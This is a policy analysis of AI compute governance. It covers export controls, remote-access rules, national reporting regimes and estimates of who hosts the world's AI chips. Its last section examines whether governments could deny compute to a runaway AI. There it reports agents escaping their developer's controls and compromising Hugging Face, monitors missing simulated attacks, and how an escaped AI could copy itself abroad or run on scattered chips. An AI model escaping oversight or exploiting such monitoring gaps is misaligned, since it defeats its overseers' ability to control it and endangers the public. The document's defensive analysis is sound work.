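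The rule also exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose videos or products for users. This exemption will be hard to police because a company like ByteDance can use the same accelerators both to rank videos and to train a language model, and an outside inspector couldn't tell which from looking at the racks. The data center would need to monitor its customer's workloads, or at least get reliable promises about them.

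Data centers that already had Chinese customers above the threshold have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a license or "face future export restrictions". BIS's leverage over a foreign data center is its ability to block the operator's next shipment of chips, because it has no police powers in places like Johor. An operator with enough chips and no plans to expand has less to lose, although BIS also threatens sanctions against companies and countries that tolerate evasion.

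Morrison Foerster calls some of the rule's statements about earlier rentals "significant but contestable". If the government accuses operators of breaking the law through those rentals, those who relied on the 2009 opinion have an obvious defense. The government can more easily defend the 90-day deadline because it applies only to future conduct.

To comply, data centers must find out who owns and controls their customers. *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (Tang, 2026) reports that overseas data centers serving companies from the restricted countries must identify their end users. BIS sees this information only when someone applies for a license or when it investigates, so it has no continuous record of who is using which chips. An operator that wrongly decides it needs no license may never contact BIS.

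Data centers in the United States appear to be outside the rule, because a chip that goes from Taiwan to Virginia and stays there is not an export, a re-export or a transfer within a foreign country. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) describes the aim as preventing circumvention through "third countries", which fits this narrower reading. On that reading, a Chinese company that loses its cluster in Malaysia could try to rent one in Virginia, though it would have to find a willing provider, and few American companies may want the political risk.

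In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule that would have covered data centers in the United States. It would have required US cloud providers to verify the identity of foreign customers and report any who trained large models that could help with cyberattacks. The rule would not have banned any customers, and it never became final. A bill by Representative Michael Lawler, which has passed the House, would instead extend the export-control law to remote access. Faisal reports that the AI Overwatch Act also addresses remote access, but for overseas data centers.

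India already has a customer check, introduced for cybersecurity reasons. Since 2022, its computer emergency agency, CERT-In, has required cloud providers and data centers to record each customer's verified name and address, ownership and reason for renting, and to keep the records for at least five years. Officials can demand this information after an incident. The rule applies whether a customer rents one ordinary server or 10,000 GPUs, and the records don't have to mention accelerators.

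### Rules on sites and operators

The EU has the broadest reporting system for data centers. Its Energy Efficiency Directive requires owners and operators to report every year on sites with at least 500 kilowatts of installed IT power, except defense and civil-protection sites. A 500-kilowatt site could run about 340 H100 chips, based on the power use of CoreWeave's H100 sites. The reports include each site's location, floor area, power, and energy and water use. They go into a European database, but the public can see only aggregated figures.

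These reports cover sites a twentieth the size of the 10 MW buildings that satellite researchers can find fairly reliably. An official could use them to list nearly every place in the EU with room for a large AI cluster. But operators do not have to report chip models or tenants, so the official could not tell a site full of B300s from one full of ordinary web servers.

Japan and South Korea also collect information on energy. Japanese companies that use more than the equivalent of 1,500 kiloliters of oil a year must report their consumption. In South Korea, projects that will draw 10 MW or more must first pass a review of their effect on the power grid. The Korean review can stop a data center before construction, which the European reports cannot. Neither country's energy rules require companies to disclose what the chips will be used for.

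Cybersecurity law attaches to the operator. The EU's NIS2 directive makes most cloud and data-center companies register, manage security risks and report serious incidents. The UK has classed data centers as critical national infrastructure since 2024, and a bill the government introduced in November 2025 would impose similar duties on operators of data centers of at least 1 MW, or at least 10 MW if a company uses the site only for itself. Regulators can order these companies to fix weak security, but have no general power under such laws to decide who rents their chips.

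China has more direct control over its data centers. Operators need a telecommunications license, which foreign companies struggle to get, and officials review the energy use of large projects before construction. Many clusters also belong to state companies or local governments. The National Data Administration's totals suggest that officials can collect capacity data nationwide, even if the method has changed. Beijing can probably close or reassign most domestic sites without a law specific to AI compute.

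Malaysia's government controls planning permission, water and grid connections, so it can refuse a new data center or limit its power supply. Like the European reports, these approvals cover buildings and electricity, while the operator chooses the tenants.

Saudi Arabia has considered giving up some of its territorial authority. A draft Global AI Hub Law from April 2025 would let foreign governments and companies run "data embassies" in the kingdom, where another country's law would apply to the data or services inside. An American or Indian authority could then have more say over a Saudi data center than nationality alone would give it. The customers Lokshin describes, who distrust the host country's courts, might accept a site there under those terms.

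In September 2024, the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) proposed that companies report existing and planned clusters able to perform more than 10²⁰ operations per second, which takes roughly 50,000 H100s at 8 bits or 100,000 at 16 bits. The proposal was based on President Biden's executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, and BIS never finished the rule. Owners of American sites still have no general duty to tell a federal agency which accelerators they run.

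### Why a model rule may give no view of a data center

The EU's AI Act has applied to developers of general-purpose models since August 2025. They must document how they built a model and give information to companies that use it in their own products. If training took more than 10²⁵ operations, the law presumes the model poses a systemic risk. The developer must then notify the European Commission, assess and reduce the risks, and report serious incidents. The Commission's AI Office can demand documents and test the model, and the Commission can fine the developer or restrict the model's sale in the EU.

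California's SB 53 and South Korea's AI Basic Act, both in force since January 2026, use similar triggers. Both have safety duties that begin at 10²⁶ operations. Japan's AI Promotion Act is milder. Prabhakar and colleagues describe it as relying on guidance, requests for information and public disclosure, without penalties for private companies. The United States has no comprehensive federal AI law, and Singapore mostly uses nonbinding frameworks.

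The AI Diffusion Rule also controlled exports of the weights, or internal values, of some of the most advanced models. The November repeal removed that control, so a company that needs a license to ship a rack of B300s to Malaysia does not need one under that provision to send a trained model there.

DeepSeek's V3 shows how little such rules can reveal about hardware. If its H800s ran at a third of their peak 16-bit speed, a normal rate for a large training run, the calculation is:

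2.788 million hours × 3,600 seconds × 0.99 × 10¹⁵ × ⅓ ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations

That is a third of the EU's threshold for systemic risk. A company in Germany with a cluster of 100,000 H100e could repeat a training run of this size every 28 hours, more than 300 times a year, without any one model crossing the threshold. The company would have ordinary documentation duties for models it put on the EU market, but the AI Act would not require the data center to report its chips.

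A single training run above 10²⁵ operations would trigger a notification. The developer would have to document the amount of compute, the training time and the energy used, and the AI Office could use these figures to estimate the cluster's size. The figures alone would not show whether the cluster was in Germany, Norway or Malaysia, who owned it, or what it did after training ended. If the owner then used all 100,000 H100e to run copies of a finished model, the training total would not change.

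The energy report for the same German site would give its address and power, probably around 100 MW or more, but nothing about the model. To connect the model to the site, an official would need the developer's contract with the data center, which neither law requires the companies to file routinely.

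## What share falls under US, allied, Chinese or no compute rules?

In mid-2026 about 72% of the world's AI compute was in the United States, 8% in its treaty allies, 10% in China and 10% elsewhere. Those shares show whose territorial law applies to the machines. The share under a compute rule ranges from under 2% to about 95%, depending on what counts as a rule.

### Four groups of countries

"Treaty allies" here means the other members of NATO, plus Japan, South Korea, Australia and the Philippines. It also includes EU countries outside NATO, such as Ireland and Austria, because estimates for Europe do not separate them. "China" includes Hong Kong and Macau. Morrison Foerster notes that US export law treats Hong Kong as part of China, while Macau is listed separately. "All others" covers Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand, India, Taiwan, Israel, the Gulf states, Brazil and the rest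 of the world.

Some of these placements are debatable. Thailand is formally a US treaty ally under a 1954 pact, but in November 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) named it a country where chips are unusually likely to be diverted. Taiwan has no defense treaty with the United States, yet the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule put it among the closest allies.

The UAE is the best-known example of a country that is hard to classify. It has no defense treaty with the United States but buys American chips on specially negotiated terms. Phillips-Robins and colleagues, who want democracies to build AI infrastructure together, warn the United States against relying solely on "Gulf autocracies". For now, how the UAE is classified hardly affects the shares, because the first two buildings of Stargate UAE are due to hold 253,000 H100e, or 0.6% of the compute the world had probably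 bought by the end of September. Malaysia's classification matters more, since DayOne's campus in Johor alone comes to about 1.5%.

A government has a legal claim on the chips in its group, but it doesn't necessarily control them. *AI supply chain country report* (Liu and Turobov, 2026) compares where companies in the AI supply chain have their headquarters with where they operate. Swiss companies hold nine positions in the chain, but only one of these activities takes place in Switzerland. Vietnamese companies hold one position, while four activities take place in Vietnam. Liu and Turobov conclude that neither the location of a company's headquarters nor that of its operations is enough on its own to establish government control.

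### The combined table

The hosting shares cover the roughly 31 million H100e sold by June 2026. The ownership shares are from the end of 2025, and the table uses them on the assumption that they had changed little by June. The ranges in brackets come from changing one assumption at a time.

| Group | Hosting share | Ownership share | Access share | Part of hosted compute subject to US export controls |
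|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 72% (65–74) | 81% (74–85) | 80% (72–84) | Nearly all |
| Treaty allies | 8% (6–13) | 7% (5–12) | 6% (4–14) | Nearly all |
| China | 10% (9–19) | 9% (8–17) | 12% (11–19) | About half (39–70%) |
| All others | 10% (5–12) | 3% (1–8) | 2% (0–10) | Nearly all |

**Hosting.** Epoch AI's trade-based estimates put 72% of compute in the United States and about 10% in China, which leaves 18%. No one has published a full breakdown of that remainder, so it has to be pieced together:

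Treaty allies = 5 (Europe) + 1.4 (Japan) + 1.6 (Canada, South Korea, Australia and the rest) = 8

All others = 18 − 8 = 10

The 1.6 figure is a guess and equals about half a million H100e. Japan's figure is also weak because it comes from the old clusters dataset.

**Ownership.** The American companies that Epoch AI names individually own 78% of the total. Chinese companies own about 9%, counting smuggled chips and the smaller Chinese designers. Foreign "sovereign AI" projects account for another 6%, and four of the five countries that Nvidia names as the main customers are treaty allies, so five of those six points go to allies and one to others. That leaves 7% with unknown owners. The table gives three of these points to American neoclouds and two each to allied and other companies:

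United States = 78 + 3 = 81

Treaty allies = 5 + 2 = 7

All others = 1 + 2 = 3

**Access.** Chinese companies rent about 1 million H100e abroad, or 3% of the June total. The same chips already appear in the hosting shares of countries such as Malaysia and Japan, and in the ownership shares of the cloud companies that rent them out. Adding three points to China without subtracting them elsewhere would bring the world total to 103%. The table takes one point from each of the other three groups, because the known landlords include an American company (Oracle) and a Japanese one, and the true split isn't public:

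China = 9 + 3 = 12

Smuggled chips do not create a second overlap, because Epoch AI's smuggling estimate covers only hardware physically moved into China and excludes cloud rentals.

The access column is the least reliable because Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* credits rented compute to the cloud company, and nobody knows how much American cloud compute serves customers in other countries, such as Germany or India. If a tenth of it does, eight percentage points move from the United States to the other groups. The low end of the American range and the high ends of the ranges for allies and others allow for this.

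**Export controls.** Nearly all accelerators outside China are American designs, so US export law claims authority over them wherever they go. In China, ChinaTalk's count gives 912,000 H100e of legally imported and smuggled chips and 904,000 of Chinese-made ones, which is an even split. The Chinese-made part is growing. Epoch AI found that Huawei had overtaken Nvidia as China's largest source of AI compute, at least on paper. Worldwide, then:

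72 + 8 + (0.5 × 10) + 10 = 95% subject to US export controls

### How far the shares can move

Here is what happens to the hosting shares under each change.

| Assumption | United States | Treaty allies | China | All others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base case | 72% | 8% | 10% | 10% |
| Fewest smuggled chips | 72% | 8% | 9% | 11% |
| Most smuggled chips, all missing from trade records | 72% | 8% | 15% | 5% |
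| Gigawatts instead of H100e | 65% | 7% | 19% | 9% |
| Unlocated compute mostly in allied countries | 72% | 13% | 10% | 5% |
| Unlocated compute mostly in other countries | 72% | 6% | 10% | 12% |
| End of 2025 | 69% | 9% | 10% | 12% |
| End of 2026 (projected) | 74% | 7% | 10% | 9% |

Epoch AI estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100e have been smuggled. It isn't clear how many of these chips the trade-based estimate already counts in China. In the worst case, it counts all 1.6 million in countries such as Malaysia, and correcting that would move five percentage points from those countries to China. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites a more typical estimate of more than 450,000 chips smuggled in 2024 and 2025, which would be 1.5% of the June total if they were all H100s and 3.6% if they were all B200s. The gap Juniewicz found in Malaysia's customs records could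 account for at most 0.4%.

The 600,000 H200s reportedly waiting in Hong Kong belong in the China row under US legal definitions, but few of them seem to have reached the companies that want them. Several large Chinese internet companies had obtained only about 10,000 each, according to the Reuters report that Crawford cites.

Changing the unit makes the biggest difference. Legally bought and Chinese-made chips draw about 2.5 times as much power per H100e as chips elsewhere, while smuggled ones are the same models that everyone else uses. If smuggled chips make up three of China's ten points:

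China's share by power = (7 × 2.5 + 3) ÷ (90 + 7 × 2.5 + 3) = 20.5 ÷ 110.5 = 19%

Cooling and other overhead roughly double a data center's power draw, but this doesn't change the shares if the overhead is similar everywhere. Measuring in gigawatts overstates what China's chips can do, so 10% is still the better figure for most purposes.

Compute whose location is unknown barely affects the American and Chinese shares, which come from trade records, but it greatly affects how the remaining 18% is divided. In Pilz and colleagues' older dataset of clusters, the EU, Norway and Japan had 8 of the 11.4 percentage points outside the US and China. Applying the same proportion to today's 18% would give allies 13% of the total. Counting only the newer figure for Europe and the older one for Japan gives them 6%.

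The date matters less. 何 reported that the United States took 78% of new compute in the first half of 2026. If that continued, its share of total compute would reach 74% by the end of 2026. That result depends little on how fast the stock grows. You's finding of 2.5-fold annual growth in sales and the older 3.3-fold rate in Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* both give 74%.

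The United States stays in the lead under every one of these changes. Even if the two least favorable are combined, by assuming the most smuggling and measuring compute in gigawatts, it hosts 65% and China 23%. Treaty allies, China and everyone else each host about a tenth of the world's compute, but their ranges overlap and their order changes with the assumptions. Any claim that America's allies host more or less compute than the unaligned countries rests mostly on an assumption about where the unlocated chips are.

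### Nearly everything is covered, or nearly nothing

The table below applies five definitions of a compute rule to the base-case hosting shares. Each number is a percentage of the world's AI compute. All five definitions exclude rules on AI models, such as the EU's AI Act.

| What counts as a rule | United States | Treaty allies | China | All others | Covered | Not covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
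| US export law applies to the chip | 72 | 8 | 5 | 10 | 95 (89–95) | 5 |
| The data center must check for Chinese customers | 0 | 8 | 0 | 10 | 18 (13–21) | 82 |
| Delivering the chip today would need a US license | 0 | 0 | 5 | 4 | 9 (7–12) | 91 |
| A government collects some data on the site | 0 | 5 | 10 | 2 | 17 (7–25) | 83 |
| The operator must report chips or customers to a government | 0 | 0 | 0 | Up to 2 | Up to 2 | 98 or more |

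The first row supports the claim that US export rules cover nearly all advanced chips outside China. The exception is the Chinese-made half of China's own stock. Even those chips may be covered, since BIS warned in May 2025 that Huawei's Ascend chips had probably been made in violation of US export controls. If so, US law applies to almost every AI chip in the world, though BIS can do little to enforce it on Ascend chips inside China.

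But the first row sets a very low bar for what counts as falling under US rules. For the 72% of compute in the United States, export law controls only whether chips may leave the country. The owner of a B200 in Virginia can't send it to Shanghai without a license, but can run almost anything on it, for almost anyone, without telling BIS that the chip exists.

The claim fails if "export-license terms" covers only chips that need an actual license, because American buyers at home and most buyers in allied countries do not need one. In the third row, China's five points are American-designed chips, many of which arrived before the rules tightened or came in illegally. The four points for other countries exclude American operators, who run an estimated 56% of AI data-center capacity abroad and are mostly exempt in the five countries BIS added in November. Four is probably too high, because India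 and Taiwan do not need licenses and nobody knows how much of the ten points they host.

Few of the chips in that row arrived under a license. Before November, a Malaysian company could import B300s without one. According to Morrison Foerster, the new requirement applies to transfers within the five countries as well as shipments into them, so it can still cover chips that have already arrived. If a data center in Johor sells its servers to another Malaysian company next year, the sale will need a license.

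The second row covers the new limits on remote access. Data centers must now perform "robust due diligence" on their customers, including checks for direct or indirect Chinese ownership, according to the text quoted in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026). The rule applies in allied countries too, so a Norwegian data center with Nvidia chips has to check for Chinese tenants, while one in Texas apparently does not. It is the only substantial compute rule that covers nearly all of the 18% of compute outside the United States and China.

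### Who has to tell a government?

The data center in Norway has to know who its customers are, but it only has to send anyone a list of them if it applies for a license. If we count only rules that require regular reporting or require identifying customers to the authorities, the covered share falls from 18% to 2% or less.

Most of what remains is in two places. The Emirati company G42 and the Saudi company Humain accepted reporting requirements in return for permission to buy a combined 175,000 or so H100e, which is 0.6% of the June total even if every chip has arrived. India also counts, because officials there can demand data centers' customer records. Its share of the world's compute is unknown, but one percentage point is a generous estimate. In the five countries that BIS added, exporters must report their sales to American-owned data centers, but the rule covers only new deliveries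 and so far adds almost nothing.

The second claim holds, and could be worded more strongly. Apart from special cases such as government contracts, the covered share in the United States is zero, because no federal rule requires cluster owners to report their chips or tenants. This is the only figure in the table that doesn't depend on assumptions about smuggling, units or dates.

A looser test, which also counts energy reports in Europe and Japan and the capacity figures that Beijing gathers, raises coverage only to about 17%, more than half of it in China. It is unclear whether Chinese operators are legally required to supply those figures or simply do so when asked, and without China the total is 7%.

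The United States hosts at least 65% of compute under every assumption above, so even if every other government required full reporting, their rules would cover at most 35%.

Reporting by very few companies could change this. Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* says the Diffusion Rule would have pushed data-center providers to "track and regularly report" where they deployed advanced chips worldwide, in exchange for exemptions from its limits. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle own 71% of the world's AI compute. If all five had accepted those terms for their whole fleets, the reported share would have risen from almost nothing to about 70%. That is an upper limit, because companies with few plans abroad would have had little reason to sign up. A reporting duty based on cluster size would also have covered a lot of compute quickly. The five largest American sites hold about an eighth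 of the world's chips, and all are far above the threshold of roughly 50,000 H100e in BIS's abandoned 2024 proposal.

### How this compares with the Diffusion Rule's tiers

The Diffusion Rule is the closest thing to an official division of the world by access to AI chips, but most analyses of it list the groups without giving their shares of compute. Brookings' *The new AI diffusion export control rule will undermine US AI leadership* lists the top tier as the United States and 18 other countries, including Australia, Canada, France and Germany. Carnegie Endowment (2025) says only that the United States already had the majority of compute. SemiAnalysis' *2025 AI Diffusion Export Controls* (2025) set out to quantify the rule's effects and said it would arguably make overseas deployment easier for a few trusted companies such as Microsoft, Google and Amazon.

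The top tier was not the same as the list of treaty allies. It included Taiwan and Ireland but left out Poland, Portugal and several other NATO members, which split the EU's single market. Those differences are too small to matter in the hosting data, so the shares for the tiers are roughly:

| Tier | Clusters dataset, May 2025 | Trade-based estimate, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Top (United States and close allies) | At least 82% | About 80% |
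| Middle (most other countries) | At most 3% | About 10% |
| Bottom (mainly China) | 14% | About 10% |

The two columns differ most in the middle tier. Part of the difference is real growth, since DayOne's campus in Johor had only two buildings running at the end of 2024. The clusters dataset also omitted most of the world's compute, and its coverage was presumably worse for rented buildings in Southeast Asia than for supercomputers that European governments announce.

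CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* responds to what it calls a common rejoinder, that the rule would affect only a handful of countries because the United States and the rest of the top tier had most of the capacity anyway. It argues that this understates the damage to countries such as Malaysia, India and Saudi Arabia. Later figures suggest that the top tier did have most of the capacity, but that CSIS was right about the damage. A tenth of the world's compute in June 2026 was about 3.1 million H100e. Under the rule's cap of about 50,000 H100e per country through 2027, holding that much would have taken the full quotas of 62 countries. American hyperscalers could have exceeded the caps, but the roughly 1.4 million H100e that American companies do not operate would still have filled 27 national quotas.

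The Commerce Department has since called the Diffusion Rule "burdensome, overreaching, and disastrous" and ruled out a return to it, according to Tom's Hardware's *US Commerce Department confirms harsh new AI export rules*. But its November rule sorts buyers similarly, except that in the five added countries, treatment depends on whether the buyer is headquartered in the US.

That makes the operator's nationality as important as the site's location. Richardson and colleagues estimated that 76% of the world's data-center capacity was in the United States or run by American operators. Repeating their calculation with the trade-based figures for June 2026 and their 56% share for AI projects gives 82% for AI compute.

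About 86% of AI compute is within reach of the US or an allied government, including compute on allied soil that American companies do not run. About 10% is in China. The remaining 4% or so, about 1.4 million H100e in June, is run by non-American operators in countries such as Malaysia, India and the UAE. The US government's main leverage over those chips is its power to refuse further shipments.

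## Could the governments that host most compute deny it to a runaway AI?

An AI system that escaped its developer's control and tried to improve itself would need chips to run on, and probably many more to train a better successor. The United States, its treaty allies and China host about 90% of the world's AI compute, so a few governments acting together could in principle cut off the AI's access. They would have a fair chance of preventing a very large training run. Keeping an already dangerous AI from running at all would be much harder, because running a model takes far fewer chips, which can be spread over many places.

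The idea of denying compute to a runaway AI builds on a broader case for regulating compute. In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Sastry, Heim and colleagues argue that compute is easier to govern than data, algorithms or trained models. Large clusters are detectable, their capacity is measurable, owners can deny people access to them, and a few companies dominate the supply chain. But these features are most useful for governing developers and states that have to buy chips and build data centers. A runaway AI could use machines that someone else had already installed, so controls on chip sales would do little to stop it in the short run.

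### How well the argument from concentration holds up

The argument that governments could deny compute to a runaway AI assumes that few countries host the compute, few companies own it, most of it is at sites large enough to find, and someone can shut those sites down in time.

The claim about countries holds up well if China takes part. In June 2026, American and allied governments could reach about 86% of compute, including American-run sites abroad, and China hosted another 10%. That left about 1.4 million H100e beyond these governments' reach, or about 4.5 million if China refused to help.

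The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* therefore starts with the United States and China. It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants to halt the development of superintelligence. The two countries would be the first members of an executive council that makes new decisions by consensus, so either could block a joint emergency measure.

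Ownership is concentrated too. Epoch AI found that five American companies own 71% of the compute, so a government could reach the owners of most of it by contacting a few companies. But Epoch AI also estimates that the five AI developers with the most compute had less than half of the world's total at the end of 2025, including what they rented. The rest ran recommender systems, smaller companies' models and many other things. A cloud company asked to cut off a runaway AI would first have to work out which of its customers' jobs to stop.

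Larger sites are easier for governments to find. Scher and colleagues expect clusters of 100,000 chips to be easy to find and clusters of 10,000 to be relatively easy. They are unsure about clusters of 1,000 and expect those with fewer than 100 to be difficult to find. Epoch AI's list of mostly very large sites covered about 26% of the world's AI compute in March 2026 and still covered less than half in December, after researchers had added more sites. Governments could find other sites through sales records, power bills and inspections, but they would need to do this before an emergency.

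### A small share of a very large stock

Even if governments controlled 95% of the world's AI compute, the other 5% would be a lot of chips. With the stock growing 3.3 times a year, the rate Epoch AI gives for the period since 2022, the time it takes to grow twentyfold is:

ln(20) ÷ ln(3.3) ≈ 2.5 years

Five percent of the world's stock of AI compute equals the entire stock about two and a half years earlier, or 3.3 years earlier if the stock grows 2.5-fold a year. The sales estimates fit the shorter figure. Five percent of the 39 million H100e sold by September 2026 is about 2 million, and the world passed that total in early 2024.

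One percent is also substantial. It was 200,000 of the 20 million H100e sold by the end of 2025, and had grown to about 390,000 H100e by September 2026. Colossus, which Pilz and colleagues identified as the leading cluster of March 2025, had 200,000 chips, and its hardware cost about $7 billion.

The 1.4 million H100e that none of these governments can reach is about four-fifths of what OpenAI was using at the end of 2025. According to Epoch AI, 1 million H100e would be enough for dozens of simultaneous training runs on the scale of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023.

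Better software lets the same chips do more over time. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to train a model to a given level falls by a factor of three each year, or about 16 over two and a half years. If that trend held, 5% of today's chips could do training work that would have required 80% of them with the software of two and a half years ago.

For these reasons, Scher and colleagues argue that the risk depends on the absolute number of unmonitored chips as well as their share of the total. This is right if a certain amount of compute is enough to do great harm. The share matters more if the outcome depends on a contest between the runaway AI and defenders, who could use the other 95% to run their own AI systems. But some attacks, such as releasing a biological weapon, may be much easier to carry out than to defend against, which would make a large advantage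 in compute less reassuring.

### What scattered chips can do

Two hundred thousand chips spread across thousands of buildings would be worse than Colossus for training a very large model, because chips that train one model together have to exchange results constantly. Slower chips and poor connections would therefore hinder a runaway AI that needed to train a very large successor.

This protection may weaken. Epoch AI notes that companies have already linked several campuses into one cluster, though not yet at the largest scale, and Pilz and colleagues expect power shortages to encourage more such linking. Some of the compute outside the United States, its allies and China is also concentrated. DayOne's campus in Johor, Malaysia, has an estimated 584,000 H100e, nearly three times as much as Colossus had in March 2025.

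Much smaller clusters can still train useful models. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s running at half their peak 8-bit speed would take two years to perform 10²⁴ operations, the limit above which their treaty would ban a training run. On the same assumptions, 1,000 H100s would take 12 days. They could match the main training of DeepSeek's V3 model in less than six weeks. The strongest models need far more computation than V3, so 1,000 H100s could not train one in a reasonable time.

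Running a finished model differs from training one because separate copies do not need fast connections to each other. *Heterogeneous Computing* (2026) identifies memory as the main limit on running AI agents and the links between chips as the next bottleneck. Sixteen H100s have 1,280 gigabytes of memory, enough for a model with a trillion one-byte values. If the chips within each group of 16 were well connected, 200,000 H100s could run about 12,500 copies.

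Those copies could look for better algorithms, write software or attack other computers without a large training run. They would still need some chips for experiments, and perhaps a large cluster to make full use of what they learned. It is uncertain how much an AI could improve itself through research alone, and the case for denying it compute depends heavily on the answer.

A remainder made up mostly of old chips would also run fewer agents than the same number of H100e in new chips. Epoch AI's growth rates for agent capacity and 8-bit compute imply that the average H100e in the stock could run almost 1.8 times as many agents as a year earlier.

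Scher and colleagues designed their treaty mainly to stop anyone from training dangerous models. If a model already existed that could cause a catastrophe just by running, they say, governments would have to control both training and use, and the controls on use would be more invasive.

### How quickly could anyone switch the chips off?

To use their legal authority over a data center against a runaway AI, officials would have to learn that the AI had escaped, find the machines it was using, identify their operator and issue an order. The operator's staff would then have to carry it out. Meanwhile, the AI could send a copy of itself to another country in minutes.

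Even the first step, identifying the attacker, could be slow. RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes an exercise in which participants played senior US officials responding to a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. One of their main needs was to establish who was behind the attack. Until a government knows that, it can't tell whether to call a cloud company, a foreign government or its own military.

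Companies can act faster on their own systems. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) describes the procedure OpenAI adopted after its agents escaped their intended controls and compromised Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. When a monitoring system raises an alert, staff have 30 minutes to identify it as a false alarm, or they must pause the activity. OpenAI says its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach.

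This procedure depends on the monitor detecting the problem. Axios reports that in a test of Anthropic's monitoring, the system missed 20 of 40 simulated attacks in all ten trials and caught only eight every time. A company also can't pause a copy of its model that is running on someone else's machines.

The proposed treaty works on a slower timescale. Countries would have 120 days to register their clusters and would update the register at least every 90 days. Inspectors might need to be able to reach any cluster within 12 hours of landing at an international airport. The MIRI Technical Governance Team describes inspections on a 24-hour timeline when there are credible concerns. Such inspections could be fast enough to stop an illegal training run that takes weeks, but probably not an AI already copying itself.

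The team also argues that a coalition could contain countries outside the treaty by denying them new chips while their old ones wore out. AI chips last for several years, so this would slow a rival government's program but do almost nothing in the first weeks after an AI escaped.

Chips that stop working by default would help more. In 2024, according to Axios, the Center for a New American Security proposed chips that run only with a valid authorization, which authorities could withhold to disable them. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that it would take two to five years to develop a version secure against tampering by capable governments that feared being caught. They think existing chips could get such protections in one to two years if governments were already tracking the chips.

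Without those upgrades, the 39 million H100e sold before October 2026 would still run without permission, even if every chip sold from then on had a secure authorization system. If the total stock grew 2.5-fold in the following year, 60% of it would have the system by the end of that year.

The options for countering an AI that has already spread around the world are drastic. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) examines a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse, a worldwide internet shutdown and the use of specialized AI tools against it. A pulse or a shutdown would not require a list of data centers, but either would disrupt hospitals, banks and emergency services.

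### The compute inside regulated countries

A runaway AI might never need the compute beyond the reach of the US, allied and Chinese governments. Most of the world's leading models run in American data centers, so an escape would probably begin there. The United States hosted about 22 million H100e in June 2026, and just over 6% of that would equal all the compute beyond those governments' reach, which is 1.4 million H100e.

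US officials know little in advance about how people use those chips, because no general federal rule requires owners to report their clusters or customers. Even the new checks for Chinese customers at data centers abroad are not designed to detect an AI.

Large American cloud companies employ skilled security teams, have strong reasons to remove an intruder, and can cut off a customer without waiting for a treaty body. A chip in one of their data centers is probably harder to misuse for long than one in a poorly run data center elsewhere. But the United States has about 16 times as many H100e as the remainder, so even a low rate of undetected misuse there could matter more than all the compute in the unreached countries.

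### Where proposals draw the line

The MIRI draft would require countries to register any group of connected or co-located chips with more computing capacity or memory than 16 H100s, an unusually low threshold. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Countries would list each cluster's location, chip types, quantities and connections, along with serial numbers where available, and would have to keep the clusters in monitored facilities.

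The memory test matters for chips such as Nvidia's H20. Fourteen H20s would be covered because they have more memory than 16 H100s, even though their combined arithmetic speed is only about 2 H100e.

Scher and colleagues also mention a phased version, in which countries would declare data centers above 100,000 H100e in the first 10 days and those above 10,000 in the next 30. The table compares these thresholds with the reporting rule the US Commerce Department proposed in 2024. The first two estimates use Epoch AI's site records for the end of June 2026, when about 25 million H100e were probably running.

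| Cluster size | Proposal | Running AI compute below the line |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 H100e | First phase of the phased version | Up to about 70% |
| About 50,000 H100e | US proposal, never finished | Up to about two-thirds |
| 10,000 H100e | Second phase of the phased version | Unknown |
| 16 H100e | MIRI draft | Probably a few percent at most |

Epoch AI's records list 27 sites with more than 100,000 H100e each. Together they hold about 7.8 million H100e, or 31% of the running total. The true share is probably higher because the records miss some large sites.

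The last row is a rough judgment. The draft is meant to bring the "vast majority" of AI chips into monitored facilities but gives no percentage. Most new data-center hardware would be covered, since a single server with eight B300s counts as 20 H100e, above the threshold of 16. For even 1% of the 39 million H100e sold by September to escape coverage, owners would have to split them into more than 24,000 separate clusters of at most 16 H100e each.

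Nearly all home gaming cards would be exempt. If they are counted in the total, roughly 18% to 30% of the world's combined capacity would fall below the threshold. Scher and colleagues accept this partly because they want to leave hobbyists alone, and they note that the threshold might have to fall to 8 H100e. If training keeps getting more efficient, any fixed threshold will allow more capable models each year.

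Other proposals focus more on tracking chips or their use. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes one option, a registry of who owns AI chips and where they are, which owners would update after every sale. Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2023) proposes an international agency similar to the one that inspects nuclear sites. Those in charge of the chips would report how much computation the chips performed, and eventually the hardware would report it to the agency directly. That would help officials notice an unexpected training run, but the total wouldn't show whether a busy cluster was serving ordinary customers or running copies of an escaped AI.
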